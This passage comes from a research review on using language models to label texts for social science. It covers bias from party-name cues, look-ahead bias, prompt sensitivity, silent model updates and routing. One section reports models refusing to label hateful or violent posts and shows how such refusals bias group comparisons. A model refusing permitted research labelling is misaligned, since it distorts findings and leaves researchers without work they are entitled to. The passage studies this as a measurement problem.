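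GPT-3.5 was 90.9% accurate, but most of the categories were rare and its average F1 score was only 0.41. It labelled secular hopes about three times as often as religious ones, compared with 1.2 times for the sociologists. For many categories, the models' errors also varied with speaker characteristics such as refugee status, sex and education. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than their neighbours did, but in GPT-3.5's labels the coefficient was negative and not significant. GPT-3.5's labels also gave a significant link between low ambitions and having a son as the eldest child, which the sociologists' labels did not support.

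Ashwin and colleagues attribute the errors to preconceptions the models acquired in training. Translation may also have contributed, because the models read machine translations into English, and the interviews conducted in Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels did much better, with errors related to the speakers' traits in only one of 19 categories, although the researchers had helped develop that method. In the 2025 journal version, they kept the finding of bias but recommended such classifiers a little more cautiously. The preprint's models are now several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but regressing the errors on the speakers' traits works for any model.

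### Party names and other cues

A language model learns which words tend to appear together. If the name of a far-right party often appears near hostile remarks about immigrants, the name alone can make the model more likely to label a statement "negative". Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested this by repeating an experiment that Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer published in 2018. The original experiment used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The researchers removed the party names and inserted one at random, or none, so that a statement might begin "We Greens stand for" or simply "We stand for". Ten human coders then judged the statements as positive, negative or neutral.

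Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model labelled every statement ten times under each of the five conditions, and the most frequent answer became the label. The table shows the changes relative to the same statements without a party name.

| Party named in the statement | Human coders | Four models together |
|---|---|---|
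| Greens (far left) | More positive | "Positive" up 13.9 points, "negative" down 10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | No clear effect | "Positive" up 6.7 points, "negative" down 5.6 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | No clear effect | Slightly more negative |
| Freedom Party (far right) | More negative | "Negative" up 17.2 points, "positive" down 15.9 |

The effect of the People's Party label was small and became statistically clear only when the regression adjusted for differences between statements. The other effects are large enough to matter in a study of party positions. Added together, the effects for the Freedom Party and the Greens would create a 28-point gap in negative statements between the two parties in the models' output, even if both had written the same sentences.

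When Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to ignore the party, the effects were similar in size and direction. With this instruction, the Green and Social Democrat labels pushed the models' answers even further towards "positive".

Human coders were biased too, but they reacted only to the two extreme parties, whereas the models also reacted to the centre-left label and, to a lesser extent, the centre-right one. It is harder to say how much stronger the models' reactions were. In the regressions that adjust for each statement, the Freedom Party's coefficient is −2.93 for the models and −0.75 for the human coders. But coefficients in this kind of regression grow when labels contain less random variation, and the same model labels give −0.72 without the adjustment. GPT-4o was also 25 points more likely than the human coders to call a Freedom Party statement negative, but it was more negative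 than they were even when no party appeared.

The pattern of changes is better evidence of a difference. When the Social Democrat label appeared, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. Human coders moved similar shares in each direction, which looks more like inconsistency than bias. Such inconsistency tends to average out over many statements, while GPT-4o's changes would accumulate. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human coders also depended on the party, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrat label and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party label. A single validation score for the whole dataset would not show that difference.

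Using the party's name is sometimes appropriate. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be a promise or a threat depending on who says it. A reader trying to work out what the speaker meant should use that information, but it causes a problem for a researcher testing whether the parties differ, because the model has used the party to produce the evidence for the difference. The models may also be relying on a party's past reputation, which would make a change in its position harder to detect.

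For 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, however, the party names had no systematically different effects. These statements were mostly about less divisive subjects. Both datasets were in German and about one country. The results suggest that party names matter most when a party is known for its position on the subject and the statement is ambiguous.

Cues of this kind can also exaggerate a real effect. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) used 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, which rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3.3 scored how favourably each article treated its topics. Chatterjee then estimated how much favourable treatment of a topic shifted the ideology label, first with the experts' labels and then with labels from language models.

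On a scale of 0 (left), 1 (centre) and 2 (right), coverage of Donald Trump that was one standard deviation more favourable moved the experts' labels 0.043 to the right and Llama 3.3's labels 0.106, about two and a half times as much. GPT-4o-mini also overestimated the effect, but after fine-tuning (further training on labelled articles) its estimate was 0.045. All the label sources agreed on the direction for six strongly partisan topics, including Trump, Barack Obama and healthcare. A researcher using the untuned models would therefore have got the direction right on these topics but the size badly wrong.

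Llama 3.3 produced both the favourability scores and one set of ideology labels, so its mistakes on the two tasks may coincide and inflate its estimate. This can't explain why GPT-4o-mini exaggerated the effect too. The benefit of fine-tuning is less certain. In an earlier analysis of 1,265 articles, Chatterjee found no significant effects for groups of topics when using the experts' labels but several when using the fine-tuned model's, and concluded that fine-tuning had created a false link between favourable coverage and ideology. The larger sample is better evidence, but the complete reversal is a reason to be careful about claiming that fine-tuning fixes the problem.

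### Ratings after the relevant passages have gone

Asirvatham and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in GPT's ratings and found almost none. They had GPT write 1,000 campaign speeches for British Labour politicians, with an instruction to leave out anything about the environment. GPT also wrote environmental paragraphs to add to each speech. The speeches averaged 93.5 out of 100 for "pro environment" with those paragraphs and 2.2 without them. The "left wing" rating fell only from 97.1 to 93.8, so a reader might still have guessed the politician's environmental views from the rest of the speech, but GPT evidently did not base its environmental rating on such a guess.

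The researchers then tested GPT on documents about real places. GPT searched the web for local business rules in each American county, wrote a report on them and rated how restrictive the environmental rules were. When GPT cut the environmental passages from the reports, this rating fell by 81%, while the rating for local business taxes changed by less than 10%. Removing the counties' names, which might have let GPT guess the rating from local politics, had no effect.

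Asirvatham and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 19% to environmental passages that the cutting had missed. They had GPT rate how much environmental content was left in each report and used this to adjust the original ratings:

adjusted rating = original rating − rating after cutting + δ × environmental content left

Here δ is the estimated effect of leftover content on the rating after cutting. The adjusted ratings accounted for 86% of the variation in the original ones. That is reassuring for a rough ranking of counties, but researchers studying politics and regulation also need to know whether the remaining variation is related to county politics. The adjustment could also hide some guessing. If the reports with the most leftover content came from counties whose politics also made the model more likely to guess, the formula would count part of the guess as an effect of the text.

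A further weakness is that GPT wrote the county reports. If it found little about a county's environmental rules and guessed from the county's political reputation, the guess would appear in the report as environmental content. Cutting the environmental passages would then remove the guess along with the facts, and this would count as a success in the test. OpenAI supported the research and employed two of the three authors, but the design would have the same weaknesses whoever had funded it.

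These results seem at odds with the Austrian experiment, where a single party name was enough to change the labels. Newer models might explain the difference, since Asirvatham and colleagues mainly used the GPT-5 family and Vallejo Vera and Driggers used older models. Within the Austrian experiment, however, OpenAI's newer model was not clearly better, since GPT-4o reacted to the centre-right party's name and GPT-3.5 did not. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 would react, and the improvement can't be attributed to GPT-5 without results from the older models on the Labour test.

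The clarity of the texts is a more convincing explanation. A speech that never mentions the environment clearly rates 0 on a scale where 0 means that the quality is absent. The Austrian statements were all about immigration, and the models had to decide which way each one leaned. Party names changed many labels that had been neutral but made no systematic difference on the less divisive statements. Context could therefore have no effect on a model's rating when the text doesn't mention a subject, yet still affect it when the text is ambiguous. The Labour test covers only the first situation, although the second is common in studies of political language.

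The task was probably easier still because GPT wrote the speeches. It had instructions to give the environmental paragraphs a strong environmental focus, and a closely related model then rated them. Real politicians hedge, use irony and hint at positions they would rather not state. Giving the Austrian statements to GPT-5 and the Labour speeches to GPT-4o would show how much of the difference is due to the models and how much to the texts. Until someone does this, the Labour result is weak evidence that newer models ignore party names in ambiguous statements.

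### Memory of texts and later events

Training leakage occurs when a model's training data include the texts a researcher is studying, their human labels or the outcomes she wants to predict. If a public dataset and its labels were in the training data, the model may partly repeat those labels and so look more accurate on that dataset than it is on new texts. A model that has already learned an outcome isn't forecasting it, so Ludwig and colleagues treat the absence of leakage as a condition for valid forecasting from text.

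Look-ahead bias is the form of leakage in which a model's knowledge of later events affects the label it gives an earlier text. Asirvatham and colleagues give the example of a company's earnings report from 2008. A model asked how optimistic the report is might score it lower because of what happened to companies that year, regardless of the report's content.

Even a small amount of such knowledge can produce a false finding. Suppose the true optimism of 1,000 earnings reports has no connection with the companies' later share returns. The model's score is the true optimism plus 0.2 times the later return, with both measured in standard deviations. The correlation between score and return is then

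0.2 / √(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.20

which is about six standard errors from zero. The researcher would conclude that optimistic reports predict higher returns, when the returns had influenced the scores.

This kind of error depends on the model because models' training data end at different dates. Asirvatham and colleagues list a cutoff of October 2023 for GPT-4o-mini and September 2024 for GPT-5. If a researcher uses company statements from January 2024 to predict share prices that spring, GPT-5's training data may include information about the outcome, while GPT-4o-mini's should not. The two models could therefore give different results even if they were equally good at interpreting the statements.

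Asirvatham and colleagues cite both Ludwig and colleagues and a 2024 study by Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa for cases where models drew on memorised information. They suggest that prompts designed to trigger recall make this more likely than ordinary labelling prompts do. To test ordinary prompts, they compared accuracy on public datasets posted before and after each model's training cutoff, using more than 1,000 yes-or-no labelling tasks. GPT-5 averaged 81.4% on the earlier tasks and 80.6% on the later ones. This fall was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval for the change, −4.2 to +2.5 points), and the other models they compared showed no significant fall either.

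This makes widespread copying of labels unlikely, but occasional copying is still possible. If GPT-5 had memorised the labels for a tenth of the earlier tasks and gained 20 points on each, its average would have risen by only 2 points, well within the interval. The earlier and later tasks were also different, so a change in difficulty could have hidden a small effect. Casanova and colleagues instead asked models to continue each text from its opening. After they adjusted for differences between datasets, reproducing the text more successfully was not associated with more accurate labels.

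Asirvatham and colleagues separately tested whether the model's knowledge of later events influenced its ratings. They had GPT invent 30 extracts from earnings calls for each of 160 large American companies, all dated to the end of 2013. The extracts used the companies' real names, but the researchers set the optimism of each extract at random. Any link between the ratings and the companies' actual returns in 2014 would therefore have pointed to the model's memory. The ratings closely followed the randomly assigned optimism and had no correlation with the returns.

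The result is evidence against a large look-ahead effect in clear texts. However, the invented extracts stated the company's prospects plainly, and memory can influence a label more when a text is vague. One company's share return in 2014 is also much more obscure than the financial crisis of 2008. For a study that uses labels to predict later events, a model whose training data end before those events is still safer.

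### Refused and unreadable answers

A model can also distort a study by failing to label some texts. Later training may make it refuse requests about violent or hateful material, or the provider's content filter may block the text. Sometimes the model answers but the researcher's software can't read the result. The software used by Baumann and colleagues read only the opening of each answer, so it could miss the label if a model began with a warning about offensive language. In another study, Llama 3.1 returned gibberish when Vallejo Vera and Driggers raised the temperature setting above 1.25.

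Refusals are unlikely to be random, because the content of a text often triggers them. In an invented example, a researcher compares two groups of 5,000 posts, and 20% of the posts in each group are hateful. The model refuses 30% of the hateful posts in group 1 and 10% of those in group 2, perhaps because group 1 contains more slurs. It labels all the remaining posts correctly.

| How the researcher treats refusals | Hateful posts, group 1 | Hateful posts, group 2 | False gap |
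|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 700 of 4,700 (14.9%) | 900 of 4,900 (18.4%) | 3.5 points |
| Counts them as "not hateful" | 700 of 5,000 (14.0%) | 900 of 5,000 (18.0%) | 4.0 points |
| Has people label them | 1,000 of 5,000 (20.0%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20.0%) | None |

The model refused to label only 4% of the posts, but the group with the most slurs now appears less hateful. If the researcher drops the refusals, the false gap is about four and a half standard errors from zero. Checking the remaining labels against human ones would not reveal the problem, because those remaining labels are all correct.

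The effect of dropping refusals depends on how they vary between the groups. If a model refuses a share a of the hateful posts and a share b of the others, the odds that an answered post is hateful are

true odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

When a and b are the same in both groups, this factor cancels out of the comparison on the odds scale. A logistic regression then still gives the right coefficient for the difference between the groups, although the overall share of hateful posts will be wrong. The coefficient is also wrong when the factor differs between groups, as in the example, where the factor is 0.7 for group 1 and 0.9 for group 2.

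One of the flagship-journal papers repeated requests until the model gave an answer, which fills the gaps but doesn't guarantee that the new labels are sound. A model that first refused may then choose a cautious category such as "neutral". Some models may choose that category from the start, which leaves no missing answer to count. In the Austrian experiment, GPT-4o used "neutral" more often than the other models when no party appeared, though this may reflect difficulty interpreting the statements rather than caution.

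The refusal rates in the example are invented to show how the distortion works, not to estimate how often current models refuse. Actual rates depend on the subject, the provider's rules and the model version, so a researcher has to count unusable answers in her own data, separately for each group she compares. Filling the gaps by hand may take little work, since coders in the example would have to read only 400 of the 10,000 posts.

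## How often the choice of model and prompt changes a conclusion

Yang and Wang showed that changing the model can reverse a published result, but not how often this happens. Baumann and colleagues tried to measure the frequency by testing 2,361 hypotheses with 18 models and several prompts.

### The test and its four kinds of error

Baumann and colleagues took 37 tasks, such as judging the stance of a tweet or the ideology of a news article, from 21 public datasets that people had already labelled. They ran the tasks on language models with about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each task had five to seven prompts, some from earlier research and some that the researchers paraphrased, which gave at least 90 combinations of model and prompt per task. The models produced 13 million labels in total.

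Each hypothesis compares two groups of texts. For 48.1% of hypotheses, the groups came from facts recorded in the original data, such as the author's sex or party. Software created the other groups by splitting the texts by length, by whether they contained a certain word, or at random. For every hypothesis, the researchers ran the same logistic regression twice, once with human labels and once with a model's labels. They called a difference significant if its p-value was below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were alike.) They treated the result from the human labels as the truth, so a model's result could be wrong in four ways.

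| Error | Result with human labels | Result with the model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Not significant | Significant | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Missed effect | Significant | Not significant | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Wrong sign | Significant | Significant in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Wrong size | Significant | Significant in the same direction, but larger or smaller | Off by 40.5% on average | Off by 77.1% on average |

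The first row gives a share of the null hypotheses, meaning those with no significant difference in the human labels. The next two rows give shares of the real effects. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion averages the two groups:

risk = (false positives + missed effects + wrong signs) / 2

For GPT-4o this risk is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31%, and for the smallest models it is about 50%. Labels assigned at random would give 53%, so by this measure the smallest models were hardly better than chance. The risk doesn't include errors in the size of an effect, which were very common. When GPT-4o's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the estimate was within 10% of the human-label estimate only 2.7% of the time.

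The larger models did better mainly because they missed fewer effects. They produced false positives about as often as the smallest model, and no model had a false-positive rate below 25%. Random labels gave false positives 8% of the time, so most of the models' false positives probably came from systematic error.

The share of published findings that are wrong also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true, so the 31% is not an estimate of that share. At GPT-4o's error rates, about 32% of significant results would be false or have the wrong sign if half of the tested hypotheses were true, and about 15% would be if 80% were true.

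The risk also varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on tasks such as judging ideology. On one task, which used essays by British 11-year-olds, some configurations had a validation F1 score of 0.93 but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This was a weighted F1 score, which weights each category by its size, so a model can score well while labelling a rare category badly, even if the hypothesis is about that category.

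### Searching for a preferred result

The overall risk applies to a researcher who picks one reasonable configuration without looking at its results. A researcher who tries many and reports the one she likes can support almost any claim. For 94.4% of the null hypotheses, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a false positive. For real effects, at least one combination hid the effect in 98.1% of cases, and at least one gave a significant effect in the wrong direction in 68.3%. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a dishonest researcher could still have produced false positives for 69.7% of the null hypotheses and hidden 68.1% of the real effects.

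These figures partly reflect the number of combinations tried. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of producing a false positive, a researcher who tried 90 would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. With 35 combinations (seven models and five prompts), the chance would be 83%. The 94.4% is therefore weak evidence about the quality of any one model, but a much better reason to distrust a significant result when the researcher doesn't disclose how many combinations she tried.

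For 99.2% of the null hypotheses and 96.2% of the real effects, at least one combination of model and prompt also gave the correct conclusion. This is little help in practice, because a researcher without human labels can't tell which combination that is.

### Why model identity explains so little of the risk

Baumann and colleagues then used a regression to find what predicts a wrong conclusion. Their predictors explained 15.4% of the variation in errors. In the table below, the middle column gives each predictor's share of that 15.4%, and the last column gives its share of all the variation.

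| Predictor | Share of explained variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% | 8.7% |
| Task | 20.8% | 3.2% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| F1 score | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| F1 score in combination with task or model | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Whether the prompt had worked examples, and how detailed it was | 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |

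The 2.5% only measures whether some models are wrong more often than others on average, beyond what their F1 scores already explain. It does not measure whether they are wrong about the same hypotheses, so the choice of model can matter even though the figure is small. In an invented example, Model A is wrong about the first 30 of 100 hypotheses and Model B about the next 30. Both have a 30% risk of error, so knowing which model a researcher used would explain none of the variation in errors. But the two models would lead to different conclusions on 60 of the hypotheses.

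Configurations of the seven best models seem to have shared some errors but differed on many others. On average, they gave false positives for 27% of the null hypotheses, while 69.7% of the null hypotheses had a false positive from at least one configuration. That share would have been 27% if every configuration had been wrong about the same hypotheses, and close to 100% if their errors had been independent. The configurations varied in both model and prompt, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

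The tiny share attributed to prompts is misleading for a similar reason. The regression included whether a prompt gave worked examples and whether it was detailed, but not which paraphrase the researchers used. If a paraphrase caused a false positive on one hypothesis but prevented a false positive on another, its average risk would not change.

### Doubts about the design

The most serious doubt is about treating significance in the human labels as the truth. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, this counts as a missed effect, although the two results are practically identical. The risk of error approached 70% for hypotheses near the threshold, partly because even a small random change can move a borderline result across it. Baumann and colleagues chose significance because so many published claims depend on it. They acknowledge the problem and report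 that their risk estimates remained largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human-label results. Errors were also common far from the threshold.

Some of the datasets were small, including one of only 150 tweets. With so few texts, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance in the human labels, and a model whose labels showed it would be counted as giving a false positive. Conversely, when software splits texts at random, about 5% of the comparisons will be significant in the human labels by chance, and a model that doesn't reproduce those differences would be counted as missing them.

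A second team of human coders would have helped to show how much of the 31% comes from this way of scoring, but the benchmark compared the models only with random conclusions, random labels and random errors. Analysing just 1,000 of the human labels, without a model, still gave a risk of about 20%, mostly because smaller samples miss real effects. The score therefore penalises imprecision as well as bias, and 0% is not a realistic target.

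When several coders had labelled a text and disagreed, the researchers dropped it. This made the human labels more trustworthy but probably made the test easier than real research. In the seven more reliable of the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, the models matched a human coder on about 89% of the texts where two other coders agreed, but on only 66% where those two disagreed. An ordinary archive includes disputed texts, so results from one may depend on the model more than the benchmark suggests. But more than a dozen of the 37 tasks had only one human label per text, so the researchers couldn't identify the disputed texts in them, and any mistakes in the human labels would have made the models look worse.

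Baumann and colleagues also found no correlation between how well the human coders agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This was a weak test, because most of the tasks with an agreement score had a Krippendorff's alpha of exactly 1 after the researchers had removed the disagreements.

Because the hypotheses were generated automatically, the average is harder to apply to a particular study. A word that defines a group can also be a cue for the model, as the party names were in the Austrian experiment. Text length can also affect errors, as in Farahat's study of job postings, where the model tended to miss remote jobs in long postings. Groups formed at random should cause much less trouble, because there is no reason for a model's errors to differ between them. The risk may therefore be well above 31% for a researcher comparing political parties and lower for one comparing groups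 that write in similar ways.

The test also limited answers to 20 tokens, which many researchers would not do. This left a model almost no room to reason before giving its label. The limit might be why Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length, had a higher risk (34.6%) than the older Qwen2.5-32B (31.5%), though the two models differ in other ways. The newest proprietary model tested was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

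### Evidence from 2026 models

Nakamura and colleagues used much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the seven more reliable studies, the human coders had an alpha of 0.61 with one another, and the models other than Mistral 7B averaged 0.47 to 0.64 with the human coders. In the other seven studies, the human coders had an alpha of 0.28 with one another, and the same models averaged 0.29 to 0.44 with them. Human coders without special training are therefore no longer clearly a better choice than a current model. However, the paper mainly compares labels, not estimated effects.

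*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) benchmarks models on 34 political science tasks and reports no single winner. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each led on several tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 and the small Qwen3 14B each led on others. The leading model's F1 score was 0.95 for judging relevance in the data from Gilardi and colleagues, but only 0.57 for judging stance in the same data. On a few other tasks, even the best score was below 0.6. A model may lead by a very small margin, so the list of winners reveals little about how much a researcher would lose by choosing another model. The low scores are more informative because they show that some ordinary labelling tasks remain difficult for recent models.

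Higher accuracy should reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion, and current models are probably safer than GPT-4o for many tasks, but neither set of results shows by how much. The most direct test would be to repeat the analysis of the 2,361 hypotheses with current models, giving them enough tokens to reason and using a second set of human labels for comparison.

### GABRIEL's accuracy and prompt tests

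Asirvatham and colleagues are far more optimistic, arguing that GPT's labels are generally as good as human ones and hardly depend on the exact prompt. Their evidence comes from OpenAI's GABRIEL toolkit, which sends a standard prompt to GPT for each text and collects the answers in a spreadsheet.

To avoid choosing favourable examples, the researchers started with about 317,000 datasets on the public repository Hugging Face and narrowed them to 338 with usable human labels. They used GPT for part of the selection and to work out how to run each task. This produced more than 1,000 yes-or-no tasks with up to 200 texts each. The best models had a median accuracy of about 0.85, and accuracy ranged from roughly 0.7 to 0.95 for the middle half of the tasks.

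This is good evidence that GPT can handle a wide variety of tasks, but it doesn't guarantee a good result on a new one. At the tenth percentile, accuracy was around 0.5 or slightly higher, and guessing would achieve 0.5 on a yes-or-no task with equally common answers. Even at the median accuracy, a study comparing two equal groups could, in the worst case, find a gap of 30 percentage points between them.

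GPT-5 compares more favourably with individual human raters. Asirvatham and colleagues took 23 variables that several people had rated, including the politeness and formality of texts and experts' assessments of democracy in different countries. For each, they measured how well GPT-5 agreed with the average human rating, and how well a single human rater agreed with the others. GPT-5 did better on 13 variables and worse on 3, with no clear difference on the other 7.

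One test of prompt wording used 300 extracts from American presidents' State of the Union addresses. GPT rated each extract from 0 to 100 on ten attributes, first with GABRIEL's standard prompt and then with 100 variants that asked for the same thing. One variant had only 32 words, and others used mock-archaic English or texting slang. The variants' average correlation with the standard ratings ranged from 0.76 for isolationism to 0.98 for focus on foreign policy, where 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly. Longer prompts were not noticeably better.

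A similar test varied the definitions of the attributes and compared the results with ratings made without definitions. The correlations were mostly above 0.8, but the correlation for anger towards the other party was only 0.64. The researchers note that this attribute was rare in the extracts and may be more ambiguous.

### How similar ratings can lead to different conclusions

A high correlation between two sets of ratings does not guarantee that they give the same result in a study. Suppose a researcher rates 5,000 speeches, half from each of two parties, using two prompts. Under both prompts the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their correlation is 0.95. The first prompt gives the two parties the same average. The part of the second prompt's ratings that the first prompt's ratings can't account for has a standard deviation of

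20 × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 6.2 points

If this remainder has nothing to do with party, the second prompt will also show no gap on average. But if its correlation with party is just 0.2, the second prompt gives a gap of

2 × 0.2 × 6.2 ≈ 2.5 points

The 2 comes from comparing two groups of equal size. The standard error is about 0.57 points, so the gap is more than four standard errors from zero. The researcher would report a clear difference between the parties with one prompt but not with the other, even though the two sets of ratings are almost the same.

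The remainder could plausibly be related to party. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small changes in the prompt affected labels more on texts that the human coders disagreed about. If one party speaks more vaguely than the other, rewording the prompt will affect its ratings more.

Both results can be correct, because the two research teams also measured different things. The GABRIEL test used ratings, and changing a rating from 48 to 52 barely affects a correlation. In a study that sorts texts into two categories, the same change could move a text from one category to the other. Asirvatham and colleagues also averaged over 100 prompts, so their result describes a typical choice of wording, whereas the 94.4% describes the most convenient choice a dishonest researcher could find.

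The prompt tests also compare GPT only with itself, so the correlations would still be high if GPT rated one party's speeches too harshly under every prompt. The tests are useful evidence that rewording a request rarely changes the ratings much when the concept is familiar, but they provide no evidence about whether switching to another company's model would change them.

Changing a prompt's rules can matter much more than changing its style. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for a study of whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with the humans at an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

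### Prompt techniques that help one model and hurt another

Researchers often try to improve labels with general techniques. *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) mentions giving the model examples of correct answers, asking it to explain its response and telling it to answer as a political analyst. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested such techniques on six open-weight models in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*. They used the same hardware, form of compression and prompt templates for every model so that differences in set-up would not distort the comparison.

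The four tasks were to judge speakers' approval of proposals in meetings of EU finance ministers, how close or distant climate impacts seemed in European Parliament speeches, whether American economic news was positive, and the topics of speeches in New Zealand's parliament. A different model did best on each task. Llama 3.1 was one of the two weakest models overall but did best on the approval task, so a researcher choosing by average score would have rejected the best model for that task.

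The prompt techniques had equally uneven effects:

| Change to the prompt | Model and task | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding labelled examples | DeepSeek R1, climate distance | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Telling the model it is an expert | Llama 3.1, climate distance | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1, climate distance | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek R1, economic news | 0.71 | 0.47 |

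These are some of the largest changes, and many others were small. Labelled examples slightly reduced the average scores of the two best models, GPT OSS and Qwen 3. Across all models, the average effect of the expert role or step-by-step reasoning was close to zero. Gains for one model and task can cancel losses for another, which also makes prompts look unimportant in the analysis by Baumann and colleagues.

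The climate results come from very few texts. Of the dataset's 1,037 sentences, about 112 mentioned environmental impacts. About 45 of those were specific enough for coders to judge as close or distant, and about 15 were judged distant. The F1 score gave every category equal weight, so a handful of different labels could change it substantially. The models also ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness. The very large falls in F1 are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a difference of a few hundredths could be.

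Model size was an unreliable guide as well. Gemma 3 improved with size and then levelled off, while DeepSeek R1 did best at 8 billion parameters and worse at several larger sizes. McLaren and colleagues learned only after seeing these results that the DeepSeek models they had downloaded came from different families. Some were built on Qwen models and others, including the 8-billion-parameter one, on Llama, which likely explains the pattern. By contrast, Baumann and colleagues found that larger models within a family generally carried less risk, though with diminishing returns. For Llama, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the risk by almost 14 percentage points, and going to 70 billion cut it by another 5.

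McLaren and colleagues' results show that a technique's success with one model is weak evidence that it will work with another. A researcher who changes models therefore has to check the prompt again, even if the wording stays the same. The study measured F1 scores and did not test any hypotheses, so it can't show how often a conclusion would change.

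## Model updates, retirements and variation between runs

A researcher's pipeline can change even if she never switches models. The provider of a proprietary model can put a new version behind the same name, withdraw the model, or run it on servers that return different answers to identical requests. The same code, prompt and texts can produce different labels a few months later.

### New versions behind the same name

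The model name in a pipeline may refer to a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which providers present as fixed, or it may be an alias for whichever version the provider currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose about their models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases, so a paper that reports only that alias could have used any of them.

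An update can do particular damage partway through a study. In an invented example, a researcher uses an alias to label 5,000 new posts every month, and 20% of the posts are hateful throughout. The model finds 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it flags 22% of all posts. The provider then installs a version that still finds 90% of the hateful posts but wrongly flags 10% of the others. The reported rate rises to 26%, and the researcher sees an increase in hate speech that never happened. If she relabelled the earlier posts with the new version, the increase would disappear, because both periods would then have the same error rates.

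In the best-known measurement of change between versions, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that performance at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between versions (cited in Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the versions were openly different. The comparison therefore shows how much an update can change a model's answers, but not that a provider changed a model in secret.

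Chauvin and colleagues looked for undisclosed changes using the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some services return along with the answer. They sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company). They flagged a change when the average probabilities shifted far more than usual from one day to the next.

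| Service | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Seven services offering open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 |

The open-weight endpoints changed about 1.1 times a year on average. At that rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about seven changes, so the fact that they had none is probably not just luck. This complicates the usual advice to prefer open-weight models, because the stability of an open-weight model depends on the copy that answers the request. A hosting company can change the software or hardware, or save memory by rounding the parameters to fewer digits (quantisation). Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only one disclosed the precision at which it ran each model.

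Chauvin and colleagues could not tell what had changed, or whether the change would have affected anyone's labels. Their method is so sensitive that, in tests on local models, it could often detect a single step of further training. Two of the hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details of the suspected changes, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

### Automatic routing

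Sometimes the user doesn't know which model answered. *The invisible orchestrator* (Sampaio, 2025) describes how ChatGPT began choosing between models when OpenAI released GPT-5. The system sent simple requests to a smaller, faster model and complex ones to models that needed more computing time, and also decided whether to search the web. Sampaio adds that three widely used programs for qualitative analysis, NVivo, Atlas.ti and MAXQDA, had features that ran on GPT models, and that researchers did not know exactly which models.

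Routing can create a false difference between groups even if every model stays the same. Suppose a product sends long texts to a large model that finds 90% of true cases and short texts to a small one that finds 70%. Both wrongly flag 5% of the texts that are not true cases. A researcher would report using one product, although two models with different error rates had labelled her data. Suppose also that she compares two groups of 5,000 texts, and that 20% of the texts in each are true cases, but 80% of group 1's texts are long and only 20% of group 2's are. The product then finds 86% of the true cases in group 1 and 74% in group 2. It labels 21.2% of group 1 and 18.8% of group 2 as cases, a false gap of 2.4 points, which is about three standard errors from zero.

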